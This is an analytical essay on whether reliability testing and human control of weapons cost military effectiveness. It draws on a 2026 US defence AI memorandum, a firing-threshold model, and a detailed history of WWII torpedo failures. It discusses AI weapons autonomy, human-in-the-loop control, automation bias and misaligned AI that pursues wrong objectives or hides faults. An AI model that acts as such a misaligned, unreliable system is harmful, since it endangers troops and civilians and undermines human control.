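# Does insisting on reliability and human control cost military effectiveness?

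## The argument that restraint weakens armed forces

Armed forces put limits on their own weapons. They test missiles before issuing them to troops, fit warheads with devices that prevent them from exploding near the launch crew, require a person to approve a shot, and forbid gunners to fire on unidentified aircraft. A restraint is any requirement that delays, limits or can block the use of a weapon for the sake of reliability, safety or human control. Forces adopt restraints because weapons fail and people fire on the wrong things. But restraints take time and sometimes stop a shot that the crew should have taken. Officers and officials disagree about whether insisting on restraint makes a force fight better or worse, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons and targeting has made the disagreement more pressing.

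The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that his officials must eliminate, alongside rules on contracting, hiring and data sharing, and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. He wanted the newest commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of public release. His central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Off Target* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, defines alignment as making sure that an AI system pursues the objectives its makers and users intend.

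Hegseth repeated the point in a speech that month. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he said barriers in areas such as testing now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes a shorter version: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

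One argument is that restraint slows learning. Hegseth told his teams to put AI tools in operators' hands, collect feedback within days, and push out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. On that view, use in the field replaces much of formal testing, and a long trial beforehand only delays troops in finding the faults that matter. Others argue that human control can make responses too slow in combat. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described a hypothetical Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds for a response. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye, while an autonomous interception in space would carry little risk. The policy group ARI concedes that even a compulsory five-second pause would put US forces at a disadvantage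 if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed.

Some also argue that restraint does damage before any war begins. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, has said that the West "has empirically lost deterrence" against China through excessive regulation and bureaucracy. The Brennan Center quotes this remark to dispute the rush behind it. Caleb Workman's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, published by the Belfer Center, describes a structured debate among Harvard students. The side defending the strategy argued that falling behind technologically is the greatest danger, so it is better to have an imperfect strategy now than a perfect one later.

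The opposing claim is that reliable, controllable weapons are more effective. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this claim during a contract dispute with Hegseth's department. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, granted that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He refused to supply models for them because, he argued, today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Neither Amodei nor Michael, who was on the other side of the negotiation, offered figures from the field. Michael relied on hypothetical attacks, while Amodei relied on a general judgement about the technology.

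In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and bypass it in the field. A hurried deployment then produces a weapon that is available but goes unused. They also worry that people may defer to a model because it produces fluent recommendations with exact coordinates. CNAS accepts the urgency in Hegseth's memorandum but still expects trust to become the main limit on military AI as the models grow more capable.

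### Three premises

The case against restraint rests on three premises:

1. Restraint costs time or shots.
2. The lost time or shots reduce combat power.
3. The errors that restraint prevents cost less than what it gives up.

The conclusion follows only if all the premises hold. They may hold for some kinds of restraint but not others, so looking for a general verdict is probably a mistake.

The premise that restraint loses a force time or shots can be false. A trial that runs alongside production may delay nothing. A pause for human approval adds little delay if the communications network already imposes a longer wait, and ARI points out that the way US systems engage already allows for such lags. Skipping a restraint can also waste shots, as the US Navy found with its Mark 14 torpedo in the Second World War. A restrained force that fired as soon and as often as it needed to would therefore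 be evidence against the premise, as would an unrestrained force whose weapons failed when fired.

Whether lost time reduces combat power depends on what else is holding the force back. If a force dropped a restraint and got no stronger, that would be strong evidence that something else was limiting it. Hegseth's memorandum called for first demonstrations of seven flagship projects within six months. The department missed that July deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status when Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August. They think the clearing of barriers was overdue, but that the department lacks the evaluators, trained staff and legal capacity to adopt AI widely. In June President Trump had signed another memorandum, which called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also made assurance, the work of showing that a system is reliable and controllable,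 one of its four pillars, but named no office to do that work and directed no money to it. One missed deadline is weak evidence, but it suggests that the rules a board can waive were not the only thing slowing the work.

Most of the dispute depends on the premise that delay harms a force more than malfunctions and mistaken attacks do, which is also the hardest premise to test. Cases in which a force lost ships or lives because it waited support it, and cases in which malfunctions or mistaken attacks did more harm than any plausible delay would have done weaken it. Some of the general evidence favours Hegseth. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of *Who Goes There* (1993) by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reviewed the history of fratricide, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, and found no case in which it had clearly reversed the outcome of a battle. But the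 chapter also warned that friendly fire makes the survivors timid, and that this hidden effect may exceed the direct losses. It added that fear of fratricide already limits tactics, above all the use of fighters and air-defence missiles in the same airspace. A dependable way of telling friend from foe would lift that limit, so this safeguard would add combat power.

Hegseth's orders would produce little evidence on this comparison. The unclassified text of the Department of War memorandum requires measures of deployment speed, operational cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not of malfunctions or attacks on the wrong target.

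### Reliability, control and effectiveness

Reliability is how often a weapon does what it is meant to do under the conditions in which troops use it. Wood shows in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that even a weapon as simple as a rifle has no single reliability score. A rifle jams least in a laboratory, more in a temperate forest, more still in a swamp, and most in a sandy desert. It also works more reliably for a trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech than for a novice. A figure from a test range therefore predicts performance in battle only to the extent that the range resembles the battle. This is why armed forces use operational testing, in which ordinary troops try out a weapon in conditions close to combat.

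CNAS distinguishes unreliable systems from misaligned ones, a difference that matters for Hegseth's plan to learn by fielding systems. An unreliable system usually improves as its makers improve its capabilities. A misaligned system has learned the wrong objective, so greater capability may only make it better at finding the wrong targets. It may also behave perfectly until conditions change. Fast updates can fix faults that are noticed in use, but they do much less about hidden ones, which conventional testing can also miss.

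Human control is a person's real ability to decide on, prevent or stop an attack. The usual vocabulary describes where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding and attacking a target, and Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sets it out:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves the shot.
- With a human on the loop, it fires by itself unless a person stops it.
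- With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time.

These labels do not establish whether anyone is in control. According to Scharre, operators have effective control over an autonomous system only if they can predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it goes wrong. Someone who presses "approve" on whatever the screen shows is in the loop but controls very little. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the underlying tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence. Scharre measures a system's danger by the damage it could do between the start of a failure and the moment a person corrects it. In the worst case, the failure continues until the weapon has emptied its magazine. He writes that militaries must weigh the human fail-safe against the disadvantage of keeping a person in the loop. Rosen and Anderson-Samways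 note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that current US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only recommends targets.

Military effectiveness is how far a force achieves its missions, counting its own losses and whether its weapons remain usable over time. How serious friendly fire looks depends heavily on what its toll is compared with. In the 1991 Gulf War it killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent. Those 35 deaths equal well under one percent of the 20,000 or more Iraqis killed. *Avoiding Fratricide* treats the comparison with enemy losses as suited to a war against an equal, where relative attrition helps decide who wins, and the share of own casualties as suited to a war whose outcome is hardly in doubt. Advocates of speed usually have a war against an equal in mind.

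### Four kinds of restraint

Restraints differ in their drawbacks and in what they guard against. A month of trials and a two-second pause at a console both delay something but have little else in common.

| Restraint | What it can cost | What it is there to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before fielding | Money, and months or years without the weapon | Weapons that fail in combat |
| Safety devices and procedures | Crew time, and shots that the device blocks wrongly | Explosions and launches that harm one's own side |
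| Human approval of fire | Seconds, or the whole shot if the operator is slow or out of contact | Machine errors that end in an attack |
| Rules on identifying targets | Shots at enemies whom nobody could identify in time | Attacks on friends, neutrals and civilians |

Hegseth's "blockers" fall mostly in the first row of the table, while Michael's 90-second missile belongs in the third. An argument that holds for one row does not carry over to the others.

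### Two errors and a firing rule

A crew deciding whether to shoot can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful engagement is firing on something the crew should have left alone. A missed engagement is failing to fire, or to hit, when the target was hostile. Let *p* be the probability that the target is hostile, *F* the loss from hitting a friend and *M* the loss from letting an enemy through. Firing carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, since the target is a friend with probability 1 − *p*. Holding fire carries an expected loss of *pM*. Firing is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is smaller than *pM*, which rearranges to

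*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose an unidentified aircraft approaches and the crew estimates a 40 percent chance that it is hostile. If the crew is one of several layers defending a wide area, a later layer will probably catch an intruder, so *M* is small, say a quarter of *F*. The threshold is then 1/1.25, or 80 percent, and the crew should hold fire. If the aircraft is heading for an aircraft carrier and *M* is nine times *F*, the threshold drops to 10 percent and the crew should shoot, even though the aircraft is more likely a friend than an enemy. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this threshold and also concludes that it can be right to act on the less probable possibility.

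Practice follows this pattern. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, the US Navy in wartime presumes that an aircraft approaching a carrier is hostile unless it can show otherwise, while fighter pilots defending a large area presume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly. Michael's example also fits, because an interception in space puts almost no friendly forces at risk, so *F* is close to zero and the threshold almost disappears. The example is a good argument for automatic fire in space, but it doesn't support automatic fire over a crowded battlefield.

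*F* and *M* must measure only the difference that firing makes. Elkan shows that people easily make mistakes by measuring costs from different baselines. For example, if another battery would have stopped the intruder anyway, this crew did little harm by holding fire. If a weapon works only a fraction *r* of the time, the expected harm from a wrong shot and the expected benefit from a right one are both multiplied by *r*. The threshold for firing stays the same, but the expected gain from firing becomes *r*[*pM* − (1 − *p*)*F*]. A force whose weapon fails half the time therefore gets half the value from every sound decision to fire, however quickly it decides.

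Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Jenkins (2020), in *Using evidence to make decisions*, gives the example of a commander judging a radar identification program, for whom a false alarm may mean shooting down one of his own pilots. In Jenkins's simulation of telling two shapes of spectral line apart, requiring "decisive" evidence kept false alarms rare but caught fewer than 40 percent of the true cases. Reducing both errors at once requires getting better at telling targets apart. Signal detection theory treats this ability as separate from the choice of threshold, and *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to a system that engages targets.

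The Defense Science Board (1996), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, argued that a force's total losses are lowest somewhere between never firing and firing at everything. A force that never fires kills none of its own people but loses many to the enemy, while one that fires at everything kills many of its own. Therefore "minimum casualties is usually not the same as minimum fratricide". Better identification lets the commander loosen the rules and lose fewer people overall. The board sketched curves of these losses without numbers, and it acknowledged that no commander has such curves available. The curves show that a force can be too strict or too loose. Hegseth's position amounts to saying that US forces are now too strict, which only evidence about particular restraints can support.

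The same reasoning applies to the decision to issue a new weapon, where *p* is the probability that it works, *F* is the loss from fielding a faulty one and *M* is the loss from going without a working one. Testing improves the estimate of *p* but delays the decision.

### Reading the historical record

Historical cases have no control group. No navy, for example, has fought the same war both with and without tested torpedoes. Any claim about whether a restraint helped or hurt an armed force therefore includes a guess about what would have happened otherwise. That guess is fairly safe when a weapon failed repeatedly for a reason that engineers later found and fixed, but much weaker when the claim is that an earlier delivery would have changed the course of a campaign.

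Failures also leave better records than lost opportunities. When a battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, as US Patriot missile units did in 2003, there is wreckage, a list of the dead and an inquiry. An enemy who escapes because a crew waited for confirmation often leaves no trace. The Defense Science Board noted that interest in identification surges after an accident and then fades. Even the count of friendly-fire deaths depends on what investigators can detect. In the 1991 Gulf War, US tank shells left traces of depleted uranium on whatever they hit, which made friendly fire easier to identify and accounts for part of the apparent rise in fratricide. Claims about missed engagements are harder to verify. *Avoiding Fratricide* cites an allegation that over-strict identification rules in 1991 prevented an attack on an Iraqi fighter that later shot down a US jet, and the Pentagon's reply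 that a surface-to-air missile had probably hit the jet. A tally of documented disasters will therefore tend to make restraint look better than it is.

The reason for a lack of testing also matters. A navy may skip live trials to save money, or keep a design so secret that crews never practise with it. If the weapon then fails, the case shows the harm done by too little testing, but it doesn't show that anyone was in a hurry, so it is weak evidence against an official who wants to test less in order to move faster.

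The same prevented error can also be credited to several safeguards. Most friendly-fire incidents follow a chain of mistakes, and correct information at any point in the chain would have prevented them. *Avoiding Fratricide* gives a hypothetical example in which one group claims that better knowledge of where friendly units are would prevent 75 percent of fratricide, and another claims the same for better identification equipment. Both could be right, but the percentages can't be added because some incidents would be counted twice. The paper also cites a computer simulation of land combat in which either improvement alone, if perfect, eliminated fratricide. Similarly, if an inquiry finds that a missing test, a confusing display and a passive operator all contributed to one shootdown, correcting any of the three could have prevented it, but an estimate of what each safeguard is worth cannot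 count that shootdown three times.

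## Torpedoes fielded without realistic tests, 1939 to 1943

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American submarines carried the Mark 14, a torpedo with three design faults, any of which could let a target escape. The US Navy took 21 months to find and repair them all. German submarines had gone to war in 1939 with torpedoes that failed in much the same ways. Japan's navy had a torpedo that worked, and it used a technology that American officials thought too dangerous.

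### How the Mark 14 worked

In the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, a former commander of the US submarine force describes the Mark 14 as in effect a small robot submarine. It was 21 inches across and about 21 feet long, and weighed roughly a ton and a half. Compressed air pushed it out of the tube. Water sprayed through an alcohol flame became steam, which drove the turbines. A gyroscope held the course, and a pressure gauge linked to the rudders held the depth. At its usual setting the torpedo ran at 46 knots for up to 4,500 yards.

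TNT is hard to set off, so the warhead needed a chain of smaller explosions. A firing pin struck a primer cap, which fired a detonator. The detonator fired a booster charge, which set off the quarter-ton main charge. A 91-pound mechanism called the Mark 6 exploder controlled this chain. To protect the submarine, it moved the detonator into place only after the torpedo had run about 450 yards.

When a torpedo struck a hull, the jolt dislodged a weight in the Mark 6 and freed the firing pin. When a torpedo passed under a steel ship, coils in the exploder picked up the change in the earth's magnetic field near the hull, and vacuum tubes amplified the signal to free the pin. The Navy cared most about the magnetic method, because warships built after the First World War had well-protected sides and weak bottoms. Enos, a captain who ran the Navy's Mark 48 torpedo project in the 1970s, explains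 that an explosion under the keel creates a gas bubble that lifts the hull. When the gas escapes, the hull loses its support, and a smaller ship can break in two. One torpedo could then do as much damage as three or four.

Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, points out that the case for this exploder had weakened long before the war. Its designers intended it for use against battleships. By the 1930s the planned battle fleet was too fast for submarines to keep up with, so the submarines' main job became sinking merchant ships. A plain contact exploder could do that, but nobody revised the requirement.

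### Why the Navy hardly tested it

The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested the Navy's torpedoes under the Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for naval weapons. From 1923 until shortly before the war, it was the Navy's only torpedo factory. On 8 May 1926, a torpedo with the new magnetic exploder sank a submarine hulk. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official war history by Buford Rowland and William Boyd, that success ended realistic trials, and the Navy made no other destructive test of the device before the war. Matthews, however, counts two live shots, one of which failed.

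On either count, the trial proved very little. A torpedo that fails half the time still has a 50 percent chance of passing a one-shot test. To rule out a reliability below 80 percent with 90 percent confidence, Newport would have needed eleven successes in a row. At about $10,000 each, eleven torpedoes would have cost $110,000, plus the cost of the hulks. By the summer of 1942, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, worth some $8 million, and had sunk few ships.

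Money was still the main reason for the lack of tests. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, puts the price of a torpedo at about $160,000 in modern dollars, and in the late 1930s Newport made only two or three per working day. Crews therefore tried to recover each torpedo after a practice shot. They replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated. They also set the torpedo to pass under the target to avoid damaging either, so practice firing tested almost nothing but aim. Cox adds that tests of the magnetic exploder used an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor.

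Secrecy also contributed to the lack of realistic testing. The Bureau feared that an enemy who learned of the magnetic exploder would find a countermeasure, so it issued a dummy version, the Mark 5, and did not tell the fleet about the real one until 1941. By then Britain, Germany and Italy had their own magnetic exploders. In 1939 Newport reported premature explosions that it could not explain. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not using proper tests. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

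### Running too deep

The torpedo controlled its depth with a gauge that measured water pressure, which rises with depth. But the pressure on the surface of a moving torpedo also depends on how the water flows past it. Newport had moved the gauge from the front of the torpedo to the tail, where the flow made it read too low. The torpedo therefore steered downward until the reading matched its setting, and ran deeper than it was set to run.

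By a rough calculation, the torpedo would run ten feet too deep if the flow lowered the pressure at the gauge by only a tenth of the pressure of the oncoming water. At 46 knots that oncoming pressure, ½ρ*v*² for water of density ρ and speed *v*, is about 290 kilopascals, and ten feet of sea water adds about 30 kilopascals.

Newport used a depth recorder to catch such errors during test runs. The recorder also worked by pressure and sat in the wrong place, so it erred in the same way as the gauge. Engineers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, and when the results differed, they trusted the recorder. The Bureau also kept enlarging the warhead without making the exercise head match, so the test torpedoes had lighter noses than the real ones. In 1938, half the torpedoes that a destroyer command fired off Coronado, California, malfunctioned, and many came up with mud on their heads from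 the bottom, 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance and rough handling.

In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending Luzon in the Philippines fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks and sank three ships. Captains reported that torpedoes were passing under their targets. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, tested this in June 1942 by having USS Skipjack fire at a fishing net off Albany from 850 yards, with the torpedo set to run at ten feet. According to the Council of American Ambassadors article, it went through the net at 25 feet. Further shots gave an average error of 11 feet.

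The Bureau objected that Lockwood's crew had balanced the test torpedoes wrongly. He corrected the balance and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then pressed the Bureau, and on 1 August the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran ten feet deeper than set. Crews could now compensate by choosing a shallower setting. Captains could not see a torpedo's depth through a periscope, so 800 shots in combat had not settled the question. Lockwood settled it with a few shots at a fishing net, which showed how deep each torpedo ran.

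### Exploding too early

The torpedoes' deep running had hidden the faults of the magnetic exploder. Early in 1942 the Bureau advised captains to set torpedoes to run ten feet below the enemy's keel. Because of the depth error, they passed twenty feet below it, where the ship's magnetic field was often too weak to trigger the exploder. Depth alone could therefore explain why a torpedo passed under a ship without exploding.

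After August 1942 the torpedoes ran shallower and met the ship's magnetic field some distance from its side, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short. Waves also set off the delicate mechanism, as did surges in the torpedo's engine. The mechanism's performance varied with location because the strength and direction of the earth's magnetic field vary around the globe. Newport had done most of its testing at a single magnetic latitude.

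Nobody could measure how often torpedoes exploded early, because an explosion 50 feet from a ship throws up a column of water that looks like a hit through a periscope. Submariners thought about 10 percent of their torpedoes did, while the Bureau's analysts put the figure at 2 percent at most. On 9 April 1943, USS Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, according to Cox, but they exploded early and lightly damaged one carrier.

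The fleet's commanders share the blame for the delay. Torpedoes were scarce, and Lockwood and others were reluctant to give up an exploder that could sink a ship with one shot, so for months they refused to let captains disconnect it. Some captains secretly did so anyway. Cox reports that they inflated the size of their targets in their patrol reports to justify using more torpedoes on each. Those reports were the main evidence on how the torpedo performed, so by hiding their violations, the captains distorted the data that might have persuaded commanders to change the rule.

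Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, finally ordered the magnetic feature switched off. Cox dates the order to 24 June 1943, while *Torpedoes* dates it to a month later. In the southwest Pacific, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to develop the exploder, kept it in use until the spring of 1944.

### Failing on a square hit

With the magnetic feature off, every shot depended on contact, and it became clear how often torpedoes were striking ships without exploding.

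In older exploders the firing pin moved along the length of the torpedo, so a harder hit drove it harder into the cap. In the Mark 6 a spring pushed the pin at right angles to the torpedo's path. When the torpedo stopped suddenly, the pin's own inertia pressed it against its guides. If the pin has mass *m*, the torpedo decelerates at *a*, and the coefficient of friction is μ, then friction on the pin is about μ*ma*. The spring has to exert a force greater than that:

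*S* > μ*ma*.

A square hit at high speed slowed the torpedo most abruptly, so a perfect shot was the most likely to fail. A glancing hit slowed it less abruptly, and the firing pin could complete its stroke. Newport had noticed the friction on the pin in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, which worked until the torpedoes became faster.

The decisive evidence came from USS Tinosa, which found the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, an unescorted Japanese tanker of 19,000 tons, on 24 July 1943. According to an account on HistoryNet, Tinosa's captain, Dan Daspit, lined up his first four torpedoes to strike nearly square on, and they did little harm. After the tanker turned away, he fired two more at a poor angle, and both exploded and stopped the ship. Daspit then moved to a textbook position off the tanker's side and fired at the motionless target again and again, using 15 torpedoes in all. Gruner,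 in *U.S. Pacific Submarines in World War II*, counts eight hits without an explosion in this last phase, and Enos counts eleven duds altogether. Daspit saved one torpedo and took it back to Pearl Harbor, where technicians found it in good condition.

Lockwood, by then in command at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island. Matthews records three shots and one dud. A diver attached a line to the unexploded warhead, and technicians raised it, took it apart and saw that the pin had moved but had struck the cap too weakly.

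The Pearl Harbor team then filled warheads with concrete, fitted live exploders, and dropped them on a steel plate from 90 feet. (*Torpedoes* gives 900 feet, which must be a slip, because an object dropped from 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, almost exactly the torpedo's speed, while one dropped from 900 feet would land at more than 140.) Seven of the first ten failed. That is a small sample, but if only one exploder in ten had been bad, the chance of seven or more failures in ten drops would be about one in 100,000. When the team tilted the plate so that the warhead struck at an angle, the exploders worked every time.

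The repair was a lighter pin, which reduced *m*, and later a stronger spring, which raised *S*. USS Barb sailed on 30 September 1943 with the first 20 modified torpedoes, and by mid-October every boat at Pearl Harbor had them. The drop test needed a crane, some concrete and a steel plate, and used up no torpedoes. Matthews argues that Newport could have run the same test before the war, so cost cannot excuse the failure to find this fault.

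### Why the Bureau resisted

The navy spent part of the 21 months disentangling the faults, since each became visible only after the previous one had been dealt with. It spent the rest arguing. In January 1942 the Bureau sent an expert to Pearl Harbor to watch crews prepare torpedoes. During one drill he turned a gyroscope backwards, and the officer he was testing noticed and corrected it. Matthews quotes the officer as recalling that the expert found nothing wrong with the crews' procedures but still blamed the crews in his report.

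The Bureau had some evidence for its view. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command reported over 600 hits and only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. Some captains claimed hits with 60 percent of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment in the same waters managed less than 10 percent. Many peacetime captains were too cautious. But the gap between captains showed only that skill mattered. A fault common to every torpedo would lower every captain's hit rate, so comparing captains could not reveal it. The count of nine failures relied on reports from men who mostly could not see what their torpedoes did.

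Simsen (2017), in *Damn the torpedoes*, argues that denial of this kind was inevitable in an organisation responsible for such a complex, high-risk device, but "inevitable" seems too strong. Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, wrote after a year and a half of war that much of the work then under way should have been done years earlier, even on peacetime budgets. He ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device until the device had passed tests as close as possible to battle conditions. After the war, the Navy set up a test command independent of the designers.

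According to Weapons and Warfare, the repaired Mark 14 stayed in service until 1980, so its basic design was sound. Its development began in 1922, so haste does not explain its faults. *Torpedoes* concludes that the fleet would have exposed the exploder's faults sooner if the Bureau had issued it earlier, which lends some support to Hegseth's wish to give operators new tools early.

This case is evidence against the idea that use in the field can replace formal testing. The fleet complained from the first month, but its complaints changed nothing until someone ran a controlled trial. Skipping the tests also wasted far more torpedoes than the tests would have used, so the premise that restraint leaves fewer shots does not hold here. The episode provides almost no evidence about human approval of fire, because a captain ordered every shot and his approval did not affect whether the warhead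 went off.

### Did the repairs raise the number of sinkings?

Wartime claims are too optimistic to show how effective American submarines were. Lockwood believed that they had sunk about 4,000 vessels totalling 10 million tons. A joint Army-Navy committee that checked Japanese losses after the war credited them with 1,392 ships totalling 5.6 million tons. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the committee left out merchant ships under 500 tons. Alden, a submarine veteran who spent decades matching attack reports against Japanese records, found that captains also overstated the results of individual attacks. They claimed to have sunk or damaged the target in 2,668 of 4,243 torpedo attacks, or 63 percent. The corrected figure is 1,813, or 43 percent.

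The yearly figures below are based on post-war counts. The numbers of torpedoes used per ship sunk come from Gruner, and the approximate numbers of patrols and merchant ships sunk come from HistoryNet. The last column is calculated from the others, except that the 1944 figure uses Gruner's total of 6,092 torpedoes fired.

| Period | Patrols | Merchant ships sunk | Ships sunk per patrol | Torpedoes per ship sunk | Torpedoes fired per patrol |
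|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 to 1942 | 350 | 180 | 0.5 | 8 | about 4 |
| 1943 | 350 | 335 | 1.0 | 11.7 | about 11 |
| 1944 | 520 | 603 | 1.2 | 10 | about 12 |

The effect of the repairs does not stand out in this table. Sinkings per patrol doubled between 1942 and 1943, but mainly because crews fired nearly three times as many torpedoes on each patrol. Sinkings per torpedo fired were about 17 percent higher in 1944, the first full year after the repairs, than in 1943, but still lower than in 1942, when all three faults were present for much of the year.

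Larger salvos probably explain some of this. In 1942 torpedoes were so scarce that captains had orders to rely on the magnetic exploder and fire one per target. Later they had enough to fire several at once. Suppose each torpedo has a 30 percent chance of sinking the ship. A single shot then sinks 0.3 ships on average. A salvo of four sinks the ship 76 percent of the time, but that is only 0.19 ships per torpedo. The number of ships sunk per torpedo can therefore fall even when the torpedo has improved. Large ships also needed more hits once torpedoes were no longer set to explode under the keel. During 1944 crews increasingly fired the Mark 18, an electric torpedo that left no wake but ran at only 29 knots.

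Other changes also increased sinkings. From the spring of 1943 American codebreakers could read Japan's merchant shipping codes well enough to direct submarines to convoys. Bolder captains replaced cautious ones, radar improved, and by January 1944 the Pacific commands had almost 100 modern submarines. Japan was also moving far more troops by sea. Alden thinks a count of torpedoes fired cannot support any meaningful assessment, because nobody can tell which individual torpedoes hit.

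The yearly totals do not establish that a reliable torpedo would have shortened the war. The former submarine commander cites a consensus among veterans that it would have, and they may be right. The tests are much better evidence of the harm. If seven in ten square hits failed, most of the navy's best-aimed contact shots were wasted.

### Germany's torpedoes off Norway

Enos writes that the German navy tested its magnetic exploder against live targets a couple of times before the war and that none of the tests succeeded. The torpedo directorate made changes that it believed had solved the problem and issued the device to the submarines.

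German submarine captains began reporting torpedo failures in September 1939. In April 1940 Germany sent all its submarines to support the invasion of Norway, and their torpedoes failed on a massive scale. The magnetic exploders may have lost sensitivity so far north, where the horizontal part of the earth's magnetic field is weak, and the iron-rich rock of the fjords made the problem worse. Captains were told to rely on contact exploders instead, but they found that the torpedoes also ran too deep and that some hit ships without exploding. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, considered withdrawing them from combat.

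His superiors responded much faster than the Americans later would. A board of inquiry met within a week of the campaign's start. It found that both the contact and magnetic exploders were defective, that the directorate knew about some of this before the war, and that it had not tested the designs enough or under realistic conditions. Courts martial convicted several senior officials. Engineers quickly repaired the contact mechanism, and duds soon became rare. The magnetic exploder was harder to fix, and Dönitz eventually had it switched off.

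German torpedoes still ran too deep until 1942. The depth mechanism compared the pressure of the water outside with that of the air in a sealed chamber, and the seal leaked. As the air pressure inside a submerged submarine rose and fell, pressure built up in the chamber and made the torpedo run too deep. The Germans discovered this by accident in January 1942. A test on a range could easily have missed the fault, because it developed only after a torpedo had spent time aboard a submarine at sea.

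In both navies, the people who designed the torpedoes also tested and accepted them, which Enos counts among the worst failings of the two systems. The German case supports him better than the American one, because the German directorate approved its exploder after seeing it fail, while Newport could blame misleading instrument readings. A few more tests under the same German management might therefore have changed nothing.

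### When caution cost ships

American torpedo policy also included restrictions that did harm. The Mark 13, the torpedo that naval aircraft dropped, broke easily on hitting the water, so the Navy limited how fast and how high pilots could fly when releasing it, without properly testing whether the limits helped. The limits made the slow torpedo bombers of 1942 easier to shoot down. At the battle of Midway that June, Japanese fighters and gunners destroyed nearly all of them, and none scored a hit. Cox reports that later tests found the limits counterproductive. The torpedo broke mainly because of the angle at which it met the water, and a low, slow drop produced a bad angle. By 1944, wooden rings around the nose and metal ones around the tail had solved the problem, and pilots could release the torpedo from 800 feet at more than twice the old speed.

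Caution also weakened training. After seven American destroyers ran aground at high speed at Point Honda, California, during a night exercise in 1923, the Navy cut back sharply on realistic night training. Japan's navy kept practising at night despite the danger, and in 1942 it won several night battles in the Solomon Islands.

Its main weapon in those battles was the Type 93 torpedo, later known as the Long Lance. Other torpedoes burned their fuel in compressed air, which is four-fifths nitrogen and only one-fifth oxygen. The Type 93 carried pure oxygen, so a tank of the same size and pressure held about five times as much oxygen to burn fuel. It could run 12 nautical miles at 50 knots, or 22 at 35, with a 1,080-pound warhead. It also left hardly any wake, because most of the bubbles behind an ordinary torpedo are nitrogen.

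Compressed oxygen explodes readily, so the British and American navies had largely given up on it. In 1940 an informant described the Type 93 to the US naval attaché in Tokyo. Naval intelligence considered the source impeccable and passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, which dismissed it because it believed that Japan could not have better torpedoes than the American ones and that oxygen was too dangerous to use. By Cox's count, the Type 93 later sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers, as well as the abandoned carrier *Hornet* and other Allied ships, and more than 3,100 American sailors died. In most cases the crews thought they were out of torpedo range.

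Most of that loss came from the Bureau's assumption that nobody could take a risk it had rejected, not from the safety judgement itself. Even without oxygen torpedoes of their own, American captains could have kept their distance or changed course more often at night. Oxygen torpedoes would not have helped the Americans much at first, because their destroyers' torpedoes used the same Mark 6 exploder, and longer range would not have fixed its faults.

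The United States also had a safer way to extend a torpedo's range. In trials that began in 1937, a torpedo that got its oxygen from hydrogen peroxide went almost four times as far as the ordinary model. After Pearl Harbor, Newport was too busy making existing torpedoes to start building the new one until 1943, and it never reached combat. Wartime demand for quantity therefore added to any delay that caution had already caused.

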